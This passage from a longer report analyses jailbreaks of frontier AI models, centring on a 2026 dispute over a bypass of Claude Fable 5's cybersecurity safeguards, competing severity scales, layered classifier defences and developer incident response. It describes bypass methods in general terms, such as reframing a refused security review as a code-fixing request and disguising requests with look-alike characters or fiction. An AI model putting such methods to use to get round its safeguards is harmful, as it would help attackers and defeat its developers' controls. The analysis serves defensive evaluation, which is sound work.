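The limit also doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack defences over several messages. These attackers succeeded on more than 70 per cent of requests, against defences with reported attack success rates below 10 per cent under automated, single-message attacks. Attacks outside the pool can also cost far less than FAR.AI's floor, as UK AISI's $330 search against Anthropic's earlier classifiers did. That search might not work on Fable 5, but FAR.AI's test can't show whether it would, because the test included no attack of that kind.

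### How a zero and a bypass can both be true

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a reported bypass, although its testers had earlier found no universal jailbreak in the model. Both can be true because a technique that unlocks one type of cybersecurity task can be real and repeatable but still fall far short of a universal jailbreak, which must work on most requests in a domain. FAR.AI's test would usually have dropped such a technique at the first stage for failing on more than half of eight requests, so the published count would still have been zero.

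A system can score zero without refusing every request. Timm and colleagues sent GPT-5.6 Sol their 360 harmful requests ten times each, with no jailbreak, and it gave a usable answer to one of the cybersecurity requests.

UK AISI's results for GPT-5.6 are harder to reconcile with the leaderboard, because those jailbreaks were universal too. Timing may explain part of the difference. UK AISI attacked the system before its launch on 9 July, OpenAI then mitigated the attacks it knew about, and FAR.AI ran its tests the following week. The attacks also differed. FAR.AI sent prepared messages and judged the text replies, whereas UK AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks in which the model used tools. The leaderboard is therefore the better guide to what an amateur could do with techniques from public forums. A developer worried about what a skilled team could do in a day or a week should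 rely more on UK AISI's findings and give little weight to the leaderboard's zero.

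## How severe is a given bypass? The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the rating scales

A skilled team can beat a safeguard within a day and still get nothing it couldn't have found elsewhere. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about whether researchers who had got past one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards had gained anything new, and about how much the bypass mattered. They had no agreed way to settle the dispute. By November, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum had each published a scale for rating jailbreaks.

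### From launch to redeployment

Most of these dates come from the account that Anthropic published when the dispute ended.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted partners |
| Within days | A security researcher claims to have jailbroken Fable 5, and Anthropic disputes it |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
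| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide, with a new classifier |

The researcher's public claim and the government's order concerned different findings. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, the researcher had manipulated prompts, and Anthropic answered that the demonstration didn't bypass the model's safety classifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes what is probably the same claim, made by the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, who reported using look-alike characters and fictional framing. Anthropic's answer could be correct even if the model wrote something it should have refused, because a prompt can beat refusal training without bypassing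 the classifiers. That would be a partial defeat, though Anthropic wouldn't call it a jailbreak.

The order was the first US use of export controls to restrict an AI model. It followed a report from researchers at Amazon, which the administration attributed to a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said at first that it had received only verbal evidence. According to CNAS, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

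### What the bypass produced

The most detailed public description of the bypass comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the White House's report on it. Willison (2026) quotes her account in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code instead, and manually turned the output, in several steps, into scripts that test the patches.

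Anthropic describes the result differently, saying the technique got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two descriptions are compatible, because a model has to find a flaw to fix it, and a script that tests a patch typically tries to trigger the flaw. The same script works as a simple exploit on an unpatched copy.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, could all find the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model Anthropic tried on the single exploit could reproduce it. Anthropic names eight, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models.

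### Anthropic's case

If eight other models can write the same exploit, a criminal who gets it from Fable 5 is no better off. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into its safety margin, the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. It sorts jailbreaks into three kinds: *minor* ones reach the margin or slightly beyond it, *narrow harmful* ones unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and *universal* ones unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. It rated every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

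Moussouris agreed with Anthropic on the substance. In a passage Willison (2026) quotes in another post, she argues that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove the capability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her, but the company had sent her the report and chose whom to ask, which is a reason for some caution. Still, she describes the method specifically enough for others to judge it, and defenders do find and fix flaws every day.

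Anthropic's argument is weakest on the exploit. The detailed list Anthropic published in July puts exploit development under high-risk dual use, which Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. The list makes an exception for what other models can already do, but only for *finding* vulnerabilities. So the one piece of exploit code seems to fall outside the safety margin, and the classifiers probably should have stopped it. Anthropic could reply that a script for testing a patch is ordinary maintenance, but then it needs to state that in its published categories.

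### The government's case

Anthropic's description of its model makes the government's alarm easier to understand. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, so its safeguards are all that keep the public from using those abilities. An official who hears from a credible source that someone has bypassed them can't wait for a long study of how far the bypass extends.

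Experts had also got past Fable 5's safeguards before. CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's model card, that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single-message conversations within hours and extended it to long tasks within days. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements could be true, and neither gives much reason to doubt that a further bypass was plausible.

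The comparison with weaker models also proves less than it seems to, because the researchers used flaws that were already known or that they had planted. It isn't surprising that other models found them too. The more important question is whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. If so, the harmless examples in the report were a poor guide to the danger. Anthropic was right if the classifiers would have intervened or if the technique worked only on easy code.

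Someone with access to both models could test this by running the technique on code with very difficult flaws and comparing Fable 5's results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to its strongest models, but its post describes tests only on the vulnerabilities and the exploit in the Amazon report. The published evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view of what the researchers obtained more strongly than its view of what the technique could do.

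Even if we accept the government's strongest case, the order was a poor fit for the problem. Its terms did not stop an American criminal from using Fable 5. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already worked without the cybersecurity classifiers, so a way to bypass them made no difference to those users. In practice, the order took both models away from the people who were using them for defence. CNAS, which takes no side on how severe the bypass was, lists milder responses that were available in principle, such as patching the jailbreak or limiting access to people with a verified identity.

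### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a classifier on the behaviour in the Amazon report and says it blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the remaining cases, it says, the model may give information that is too general to help an attacker. The figure applies only to that technique, so it doesn't show how the classifier would handle defensive work presented differently.

Resilient Cyber states that CAISI, the US government's testing centre, independently verified the 99 per cent figure. Anthropic claims only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic is reporting CAISI's opinion accurately, that is awkward for the government, because CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order.

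Anthropic acknowledges that its fix, a new classifier, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had predicted. Safeguards can also hinder people who study jailbreaks. When Resilient Cyber's author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on the subject, the classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

This episode shows why a severity rating has to measure how much an attacker gains as well as how completely the defence fails. If the exploit counts as prohibited help, the defence failed almost completely, because every layer that acts in real time missed it and the answer was usable. Yet an attacker would have gained almost nothing from that answer.

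### Anthropic's draft scale

According to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show that successful prompts are easy to find or give an attacker anything valuable. Bypasses will keep turning up, so developers need some way to decide which ones are urgent.

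Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, in July. It has five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes and adds the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far one successful use takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have.
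- **Breadth:** how many different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows about hacking, while ease depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting. A technique can therefore produce expert-level exploits but need a very patient prompter. Poor output lowers the gain. If a jailbroken model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick them out.

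Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A textbook example of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, gets CJS-0 because many tutorials contain it.

Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic in spirit, which suggests a reason for adding the scores. Suppose that the risk is roughly a product of gain $G$, breadth $B$, ease $E$ and discoverability $D$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

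$$R = G \times B \times E \times D, \qquad \log R = \log G + \log B + \log E + \log D.$$

One more point on any axis then multiplies the risk by about the same factor. (Anthropic doesn't give this derivation.)

However, adding the scores gives a misleading result when the gain is zero. The product would be zero, but the sum could still be high because of the other three axes, so a useless technique that everybody knew and anybody could use would look dangerous. Anthropic avoids this by ending the scoring at CJS-0 whenever the gain is zero. A zero on another axis doesn't end the scoring, because the technique could still do harm. For example, a technique that only its finder knows about scores zero for discoverability but may still be harmful.

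### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in a widely used Java component. The flaw became public in December 2021, and in Anthropic's hypothetical examples a jailbroken model finds it at different times.

In the 2021 version, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the capability gain is very large. The total still depends on the other axes. Suppose that the technique finds this one flaw and nothing else, takes some skill to use, and is known only to a researcher who has reported it in confidence. Under Anthropic's rules, breadth and discoverability are then both zero. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, the scores might be

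$$4 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6.$$

Compare a prompt that is all over the internet and helps beginners slightly with many kinds of attack:

$$1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13.$$

These numbers are invented, but they show how a sum could rank a minor nuisance well above a way of breaking into servers worldwide. This is presumably why Anthropic treats the sum as a floor, so a scorer may raise the final level but not lower it. One listed reason to raise it is output that reveals a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely used software, as Log4Shell was in 2021, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

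In the present-day version, the model does the same thing, but the score is CJS-0. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the gain from the jailbreak is zero and the other axes don't matter. The flaw is just as dangerous as before to a company that never patched it, but the rating measures only what the jailbreak adds.

The same rule would determine the Amazon finding's score. If Anthropic's comparison is right and complete, the gain is zero and the bypass is CJS-0. But another scorer might give it a gain of one, perhaps because Fable 5 saved the attacker some time. Breadth would then be above zero, because the technique revealed several vulnerabilities. Discoverability would be high, because programmers ask models to fix code all the time. Only ease might be low, given the manual steps that Moussouris describes. A one-point disagreement about the gain could therefore move the rating from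 informational to low or medium, or possibly higher. Using the scale in June would have made the dispute clearer without settling it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0

The Forum released its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari says it is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to get round cybersecurity safeguards and to help developers see which weaknesses need attention. According to Tom's Hardware, the framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's *severity*, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its *likelihood*. The Forum adds the severity and likelihood scores to get a final rating from low to critical.

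| Component | Lowest score, Anthropic | Lowest score, Forum | Highest score, Anthropic | Highest score, Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Nothing beyond existing models or tools | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | About as capable as the model with no safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | One vulnerability | One action or target | Many different tasks or targets | At least two unrelated categories of attack |
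| Ease of use | Skilled prompting and many retries | Constant steering by an expert | Works on the first or second try | A novice gets an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Very high spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Already public | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar and says, without confirmation, that Anthropic, a founding member of the Forum, may have contributed to the second.

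The scales differ most clearly at the top of the gain component. Anthropic's highest score depends on how much the jailbreak helps experts, while the Forum's depends on how much of the model's own ability the jailbreak recovers. These criteria give much the same result for a model as strong as Fable 5, but not for a weak one. A jailbreak might restore everything a weak model can do and still add nothing to what existing tools offer, so it would fit the Forum's descriptions of both its highest and lowest scores. Presumably the lowest score should apply, since the Forum considers a jailbreak with no gain to be outside the scale's purpose.

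The Forum also gives gain more control over the result. Anthropic adds any gain score above zero to the scores on the other axes, while the Forum uses gain to set a floor and a ceiling for those scores. This should prevent a trivial but popular prompt from rising as far as it did in the example above. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

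In June, CNAS had proposed a different set of axes for the government to use. Two of them, *universality* and *diffusion*, resemble breadth and discoverability. *Unlocks* covers how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it. The fourth, *depth*, has no close counterpart in the other scales. It covers whether the jailbreak works for one message, for a conversation or for a long task that the model carries out alone. This is useful for models that can use a computer, because a technique that gets one forbidden paragraph may fail when the model has to take 200 steps while a classifier monitors it.

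### How surviving layers affect the score

Neither scale has a component for the safeguards that held, so they affect the score only by changing what the attacker gets and how hard it is to get. That effect is uneven across five kinds of partial defeat.

| What held | What the attacker has | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| An output classifier cut off the ransomware after six lines | Code that doesn't run | Gain falls to zero |
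| A classifier sent the request to Opus 4.8, which answered it | Something Opus 4.8 can write | Gain falls to zero, because Opus 4.8 was already available |
| Refusal training left out the hardest step | A general outline | Gain falls, because the attacker has to supply the expertise |
| The classifiers stopped 99 attempts in 100 | A working exploit after many tries | Ease falls, gain stays the same |
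| Monitoring closed the account an hour later | A working exploit | Little or none |

A safeguard that spoils the answer can lower the rating as far as CJS-0, while a ban hardly changes it. Anthropic's ease axis counts human effort, so losing accounts might lower the score a little if the attack needs many sessions. Otherwise, a technique that gets its user banned within the hour would score the same as one that nobody notices. This is reasonable for a single exploit, since the attacker already has it, but it overstates the risk of a long intrusion that needs the model's help every day.

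More seriously, a zero rating can depend entirely on one safeguard. Suppose a disguised request gets past the input classifier and the refusal training, and the model writes working ransomware, but the output classifier blocks it. The attacker gets no usable output, so the gain is zero and the rating is CJS-0. The rating would be the same if the model couldn't write working ransomware. But only in the first case would a miss by the output classifier release a working program.

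A developer can tell these cases apart by scoring the jailbreak twice, once against the running system and once with the layer that held switched off in a private test. If both scores are zero, the bypass is trivial. If the second is high, the likely harm depends on how often the remaining layer misses attacks that beat the others. Writing $G$ for the gain that the full answer would give, measured as an amount of help rather than as a score, the average gain per attempt that gets that far is

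$$P(\text{last layer misses} \mid \text{the others missed}) \times G.$$

In the earlier example with four attack families, the average gain would be about 22 times as large if the two layers shared a weakness. But a report of one blocked attempt would look the same either way and get the same rating.

Both scores have to be reported with a list of the safeguards that were on. Otherwise a researcher who attacks a bare model and a developer who rates the finished service may report very different severity levels for the same technique, and each may think the other is being dishonest.

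### Developers who rate themselves

Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have a credibility problem, just as a scoring system for software flaws would if software vendors ran it. Testers already complain about this. An AI Frontiers article co-written by Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says that laboratories listen to outside findings but contest their severity and set the timetable for fixes themselves.

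Anthropic's rule that nobody may lower the initial score offers some protection, because it would stop a company from calculating a high rating and then finding reasons to lower it. But it wouldn't stop a company from setting the gain to zero at the start, and the gain is the axis on which the developer has the most information and the strongest interest in a low number. The Forum's involvement doesn't remove the conflict of interest either, since AI developers founded it.

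Someone other than the developer could rate a bypass's severity. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test them on models from across the industry. A permanent process like this would have been valuable in June. But government raters can be wrong too, and they have reason to overrate a bypass if they expect to be blamed for missing one. The Resilient Cyber essay favours an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and the essay's author discloses being a founding member of that project. AIVSS covers much more than jailbreaks. Its founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so using it would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it.

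Whether others can check a rating may matter more than who makes it. For example, anybody with the Amazon report and access to the eight other models could repeat Anthropic's comparison. A developer that claims zero gain could give a trusted outsider the prompts, outputs and settings for every model it compared. The settings matter because a model that answers with its normal safeguards on is evidence of what attackers can already get, while one that answers only after its own jailbreak is weaker evidence.

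### The moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what else is available, and that changes over time. Tom's Hardware points out that a zero on the Forum's scale in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028. Its example is an attack that floods a website with traffic. A jailbroken model that can do this isn't much help to criminals, because they can already buy such attacks on the black market, but the score would rise if the model's attack were better than the ones for sale.

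There is a good argument for letting the baseline move. If every scanner finds a flaw, blocking one model from finding it hinders defenders but not attackers. A fixed baseline would also fill the top of the scale with jailbreaks that stopped mattering years ago.

The drawback is that every company can point to the others. FAR.AI notes in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) that an attacker refused by one model can move to the next, and Grok 4.5 was cheap to jailbreak in its tests. Anything a jailbroken Grok 4.5 can do is arguably part of the baseline, so a bypass of Fable 5 that unlocked the same help would add nothing. If three companies released equally capable models and somebody jailbroke all three in the same week, each company could truthfully say that the other two models already offered the same capability. Each could then rate its own bypass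 as zero, even though together they had released a capability that none of them would have released alone.

A stricter rule would count only what people can get from other models with working safeguards, plus tools that nobody can withdraw, such as published exploits and freely downloadable models. One company's unpatched jailbreak then wouldn't excuse another's. The rule would exaggerate the immediate effect of fixing any single model, but it would preserve each company's reason to fix its own. Anthropic's defence in the Amazon case would still hold, provided that the other models answered without a jailbreak.

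The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that the industry might benefit from common practices. Until those practices exist, a rating needs a date and a list of the tools in the comparison. It also needs to be revised up as well as down, because a gain of zero can become positive again if the other developers fix their models.

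### What a severity score leaves out

Both scales resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber argues that AI developers should also learn from its failures. CVSS became the usual way to decide what to fix first, although its base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. The essay cites research that found ranking flaws by this score alone was no better than choosing them at random. The US government's cybersecurity agency has since stopped basing its deadlines on CVSS and adopted a decision framework that uses more of the context.

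Jailbreak scales are a little better, because ease and discoverability are at least guesses about how likely an attack is. But the scales don't include direct evidence of use, which Anthropic considers separately when it decides how to respond. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems.

The scales also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber observes that the same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The model's developer often can't know which one a customer has built, so the customer has to adjust the rating. Most companies never did this for CVSS, and Resilient Cyber doubts they will for jailbreaks.

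### Bypasses that combine

A scale that rates jailbreaks one at a time can miss the danger of combining them. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that seemed impossible to exploit until it combined them with a hijacking technique. On a literal reading of either scale, neither flaw alone would have counted as providing any capability gain.

Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting a scorer raise the level of a jailbreak that links with other open findings and makes the combined risk materially worse. But the draft ends the scoring when the gain is zero, and it doesn't make clear whether a scorer can still raise the level of such a finding. If not, the provision excludes the bypasses for which it matters most, those that are harmless alone because another layer holds.

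The simplest remedy is to rate the whole chain as a single jailbreak, using the gain, breadth and ease of the finished attack. That works only once somebody has noticed that the separate bypasses work together. Developers therefore need to keep findings rated zero on file and score them again whenever someone reports a new bypass of another layer, in case the two can be combined.

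## What a developer should do after a partial defeat

After rating a bypass, a developer has to decide how to respond, usually within days and while customers are using the model. It can follow the steps CNAS proposed for the US government, from reproducing the attack to choosing a response. It can also run tests that outsiders can't, such as switching off one layer in a private copy of the service.

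Suppose a researcher reports a way of disguising requests, and has used it to ask a public model for ransomware. The input classifier missed the request and the model began to write the program, but the output classifier blocked the answer before any of it appeared. The input classifier, the model and the output classifier can each block a request alone. The developer also reviews stored conversations and closes accounts after repeated flags.

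### Reproducing the bypass

The developer should first repeat the attack from an ordinary account on the service its customers use, because a test copy may run different versions or settings. It should also check every other way customers can reach the model. Anthropic, for example, regularly sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to Amazon's and Google's clouds to confirm that its classifiers block the same content on each.

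A safeguard may not be running on every route to the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms on which contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. A flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking, but anyone testing the public service would have found the classifiers working normally. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from this that people who claim to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way to avoid them altogether. The developer should therefore ask exactly how the researcher reached the model.

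In the invented case, the developer makes 50 jailbreak attempts. The input classifier misses 45, the model starts to comply with 40 of those, and the output classifier stops all 40. The developer records a result for each layer and marks the output classifier as "not reached" in the other 10 attempts.

### Testing the layers that held

Next, the developer switches off the failed layers in a private copy of the system, so that every attempt reaches the output classifier. An attacker who gets better at disguising requests may eventually get them all past the first two layers, and the defence would then depend on the output classifier's miss rate.

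Switching off refusal training means using a copy of the model that never had it. That copy may write plainer answers than a jailbroken model, and the classifier may recognise them more easily. The test should therefore include answers that the real jailbreak produced.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a similar reason for making tests easier for the attacker. A real attacker might put in much more effort than a red team can, so the developer compensates by giving the team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening their thresholds. The paper also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, to reduce shared blind spots. The builders of an output classifier, for example, will tend to test it with the disguises they thought of when they built it.

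To rate the severity, the developer has already run the attack with the last layer, the output classifier, turned off. The model wrote a working program, so the bypass would matter if the classifier missed that program.

### Trying variants

The output classifier may have held only against the reported wording. A weak jailbreak can also lead to a strong one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the government testers built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one.

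The red team in the invented case therefore prepares five variants, including one that also asks for the answer in disguise. It tries each on 60 harmful requests, and the output classifier stops all 300 attempts. The classifier's miss rate over the whole set is therefore below about 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But an attacker would use the best variant, and 60 tests of one variant show only that the miss rate for that variant is below about 4.9 per cent, at the same confidence level.

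Suppose the developer normally closes an account after 12 blocked attempts. At a miss rate of 4.9 per cent, the chance of getting a working program in 12 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.049)^{12} \approx 45\%.$$

If the developer closes accounts that use this disguise after three blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 14 per cent per account. The true figures may be close to zero, because 4.9 per cent is only the highest rate consistent with the test results, but stricter account limits are an easy precaution until the developer has run more tests.

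### Searching past traffic

Someone else may have found the technique before the researcher did, so the developer should search stored conversations for earlier attempts. Searching with the output classifier would mostly find attempts it had already stopped. The developer should instead use a stronger model to read the conversations and have people check what it flags.

Anthropic, for example, reviewed the contractor traffic by running Claude Sonnet 5 over everything people had typed during the affected period, according to The Next Web. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations had possible dual uses.

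The review was possible because the raw transcripts still existed, even though the flag that turned off blocking had also turned off the logs that normally alert reviewers. A developer that keeps conversations for only 30 days can't tell whether anybody used a jailbreak three months ago, and some customers' conversations may not be available at all. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* offers eligible customers zero data retention until the launch of a new system that will store the data on infrastructure the customer controls.

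Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had made offline monitoring a lower priority because the results weren't actionable enough, though in July it again listed monitoring among Fable 5's safeguards. A search prompted by a specific report should be more productive than general monitoring because the reviewers know what to look for. In the invented case, they find three other accounts that tried the disguise. Those accounts had 31 blocked attempts between them and received no harmful answers.

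### Reaching a decision

CNAS lists the possible responses in rough order of severity: patch the jailbreak, fix the safeguards more broadly, limit access to people with verified identities, or end public access. Anthropic says its choice and timetable depend on whether the jailbreak is public, how universal it is, how well it preserves the model's abilities, what each response would require, and how each would affect legitimate users.

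The developer in the invented case keeps the model available because the technique isn't public, the output classifier has stopped every version of it, and the search found no successful use. Withdrawing the model would deprive every customer of it to prevent an attack that has not yet succeeded. The developer instead retrains the input classifier on all five variants, closes accounts sooner until the retraining is finished, and then repeats the tests.

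One different test result would reverse this decision. Suppose the researcher's original report were the same, but the variant that also disguises the answer had got past the output classifier in 30 of its 60 tests. An attacker would then need about two tries on average to get a working program, and even a limit of three tries per account would leave an 87.5 per cent chance of success. The developer would have to restrict access immediately, either by limiting the model to verified customers or, if that would take too long, by withdrawing it. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model wouldn't help, because the classifiers don't flag these requests.

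### Narrow and broad patches

Suppose the developer can choose between two patches. The narrow one recognises the reported disguise and one of the five variants. The broad one catches all five, but it also blocks 4 per cent of harmless requests that contain unusual text, such as translations and file conversions. If customers send 200,000 such requests a day, the broad patch blocks 8,000 of them a day, while the search found only 31 earlier attempts by other people.

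A third option is for the broad patch to send requests to a slower, more accurate classifier instead of blocking them. Training on imitations of the reported attack, as in *Rapid Response*, may also help a narrow patch stop more variants. Anthropic has found that many of the universal jailbreaks it learns about exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a patch for one may also stop others that nobody has reported. The developer still has to test the patch, because it can also create new weaknesses. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before it deploys a significant change to its classifiers.

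Anthropic's experience with biology shows that a broad block can disrupt harmless work. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, reports that users of Fable 5 complained that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that sessions stopped mid-task. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that, in its own testing, it had cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 per cent.

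The 85 per cent fall covers all biology fallbacks, so it doesn't show how many of the earlier ones were mistakes, although most probably were, or whether the new rules miss dangerous requests more often. Anthropic had a serious reason for its caution. Constantin reports that in Anthropic's tests the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker significant help that was unavailable elsewhere. Under those conditions, a very broad block can be a reasonable temporary measure if the developer keeps working to narrow it.

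A fall in false positives can also come from a change in the rules. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 per cent fewer false positives, partly because Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. A developer should report that part of the reduction separately from any gain in the classifier's accuracy.

### Scoring risk and refusals together

A test that measures only harmful answers gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything. Scale AI's FORTRESS benchmark therefore pairs each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Experts wrote the prompts, which cover weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime.

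Each harmful prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains usable help. Three language models judge the answer, and its harm score is the percentage of questions to which most of them say yes. The average over all the harmful prompts is the model's *risk score*. The *over-refusal score* is the percentage of 500 harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better on both. These examples are from older models:

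| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, with extended thinking | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 share first place because the margins of error on their risk scores overlap, but Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts. The ranking uses only the risk score, so these refusals don't count against Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than Opus 4 on both measures, so a developer can sometimes reduce risk without refusing more.

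FORTRESS uses single prompts, so it can't replace a test of the reported attack. But a developer can copy its design by pairing each disguised harmful request with a harmless one in the same disguise and running both sets before and after the patch. In the invented case, this would have revealed the 4 per cent of wrongful blocks before they affected any customers.

### Reporting and sharing bypasses

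A developer cannot begin any of these steps until it hears about the bypass. Anthropic runs two programmes through HackerOne with very different terms. In the biology programme, it pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for narrower ones. Participants need approval, sign a non-disclosure agreement and try to get the model to answer a set of eight questions. An average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025.

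The programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 opened in July 2026. According to AI Frontiers, it doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected developers. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* also lists an email address where users can report jailbreaks.

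In their AI Frontiers article, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave found that, as of August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, so it relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

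Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise the non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's biology programme forbids participants to discuss even jailbreaks that it has already fixed, unless it consents. Some secrecy is necessary while a dangerous technique still works, but a permanent ban also prevents outsiders from learning how long the repair took. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and would always let them inform governments and other affected developers. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from better terms, but readers can check most of their claims about the programmes against the published rules.

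Partial defeats give developers a particular reason to share what they learn. The disguise in the invented case failed because the company had a good output classifier. The same disguise could succeed completely at a company without one, and that company might never hear of it because the first company considered the defeat minor.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share information through the Frontier Model Forum. AI Frontiers proposes adding an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer at once and give them a limited time to fix the problem before publication. The proposal is based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, can already send reports about AI systems to the center.

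Sharing has risks too. Anyone who receives a working jailbreak could leak it, and publication might have to wait for the slowest developer. Developers can reduce both problems by sharing a description of the attack family and harmless test examples, and sending the working prompt only to companies that need it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shares intelligence about malicious operations with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. That practice might not cover a bypass that nobody has misused yet.

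### How the finding enters a safety case

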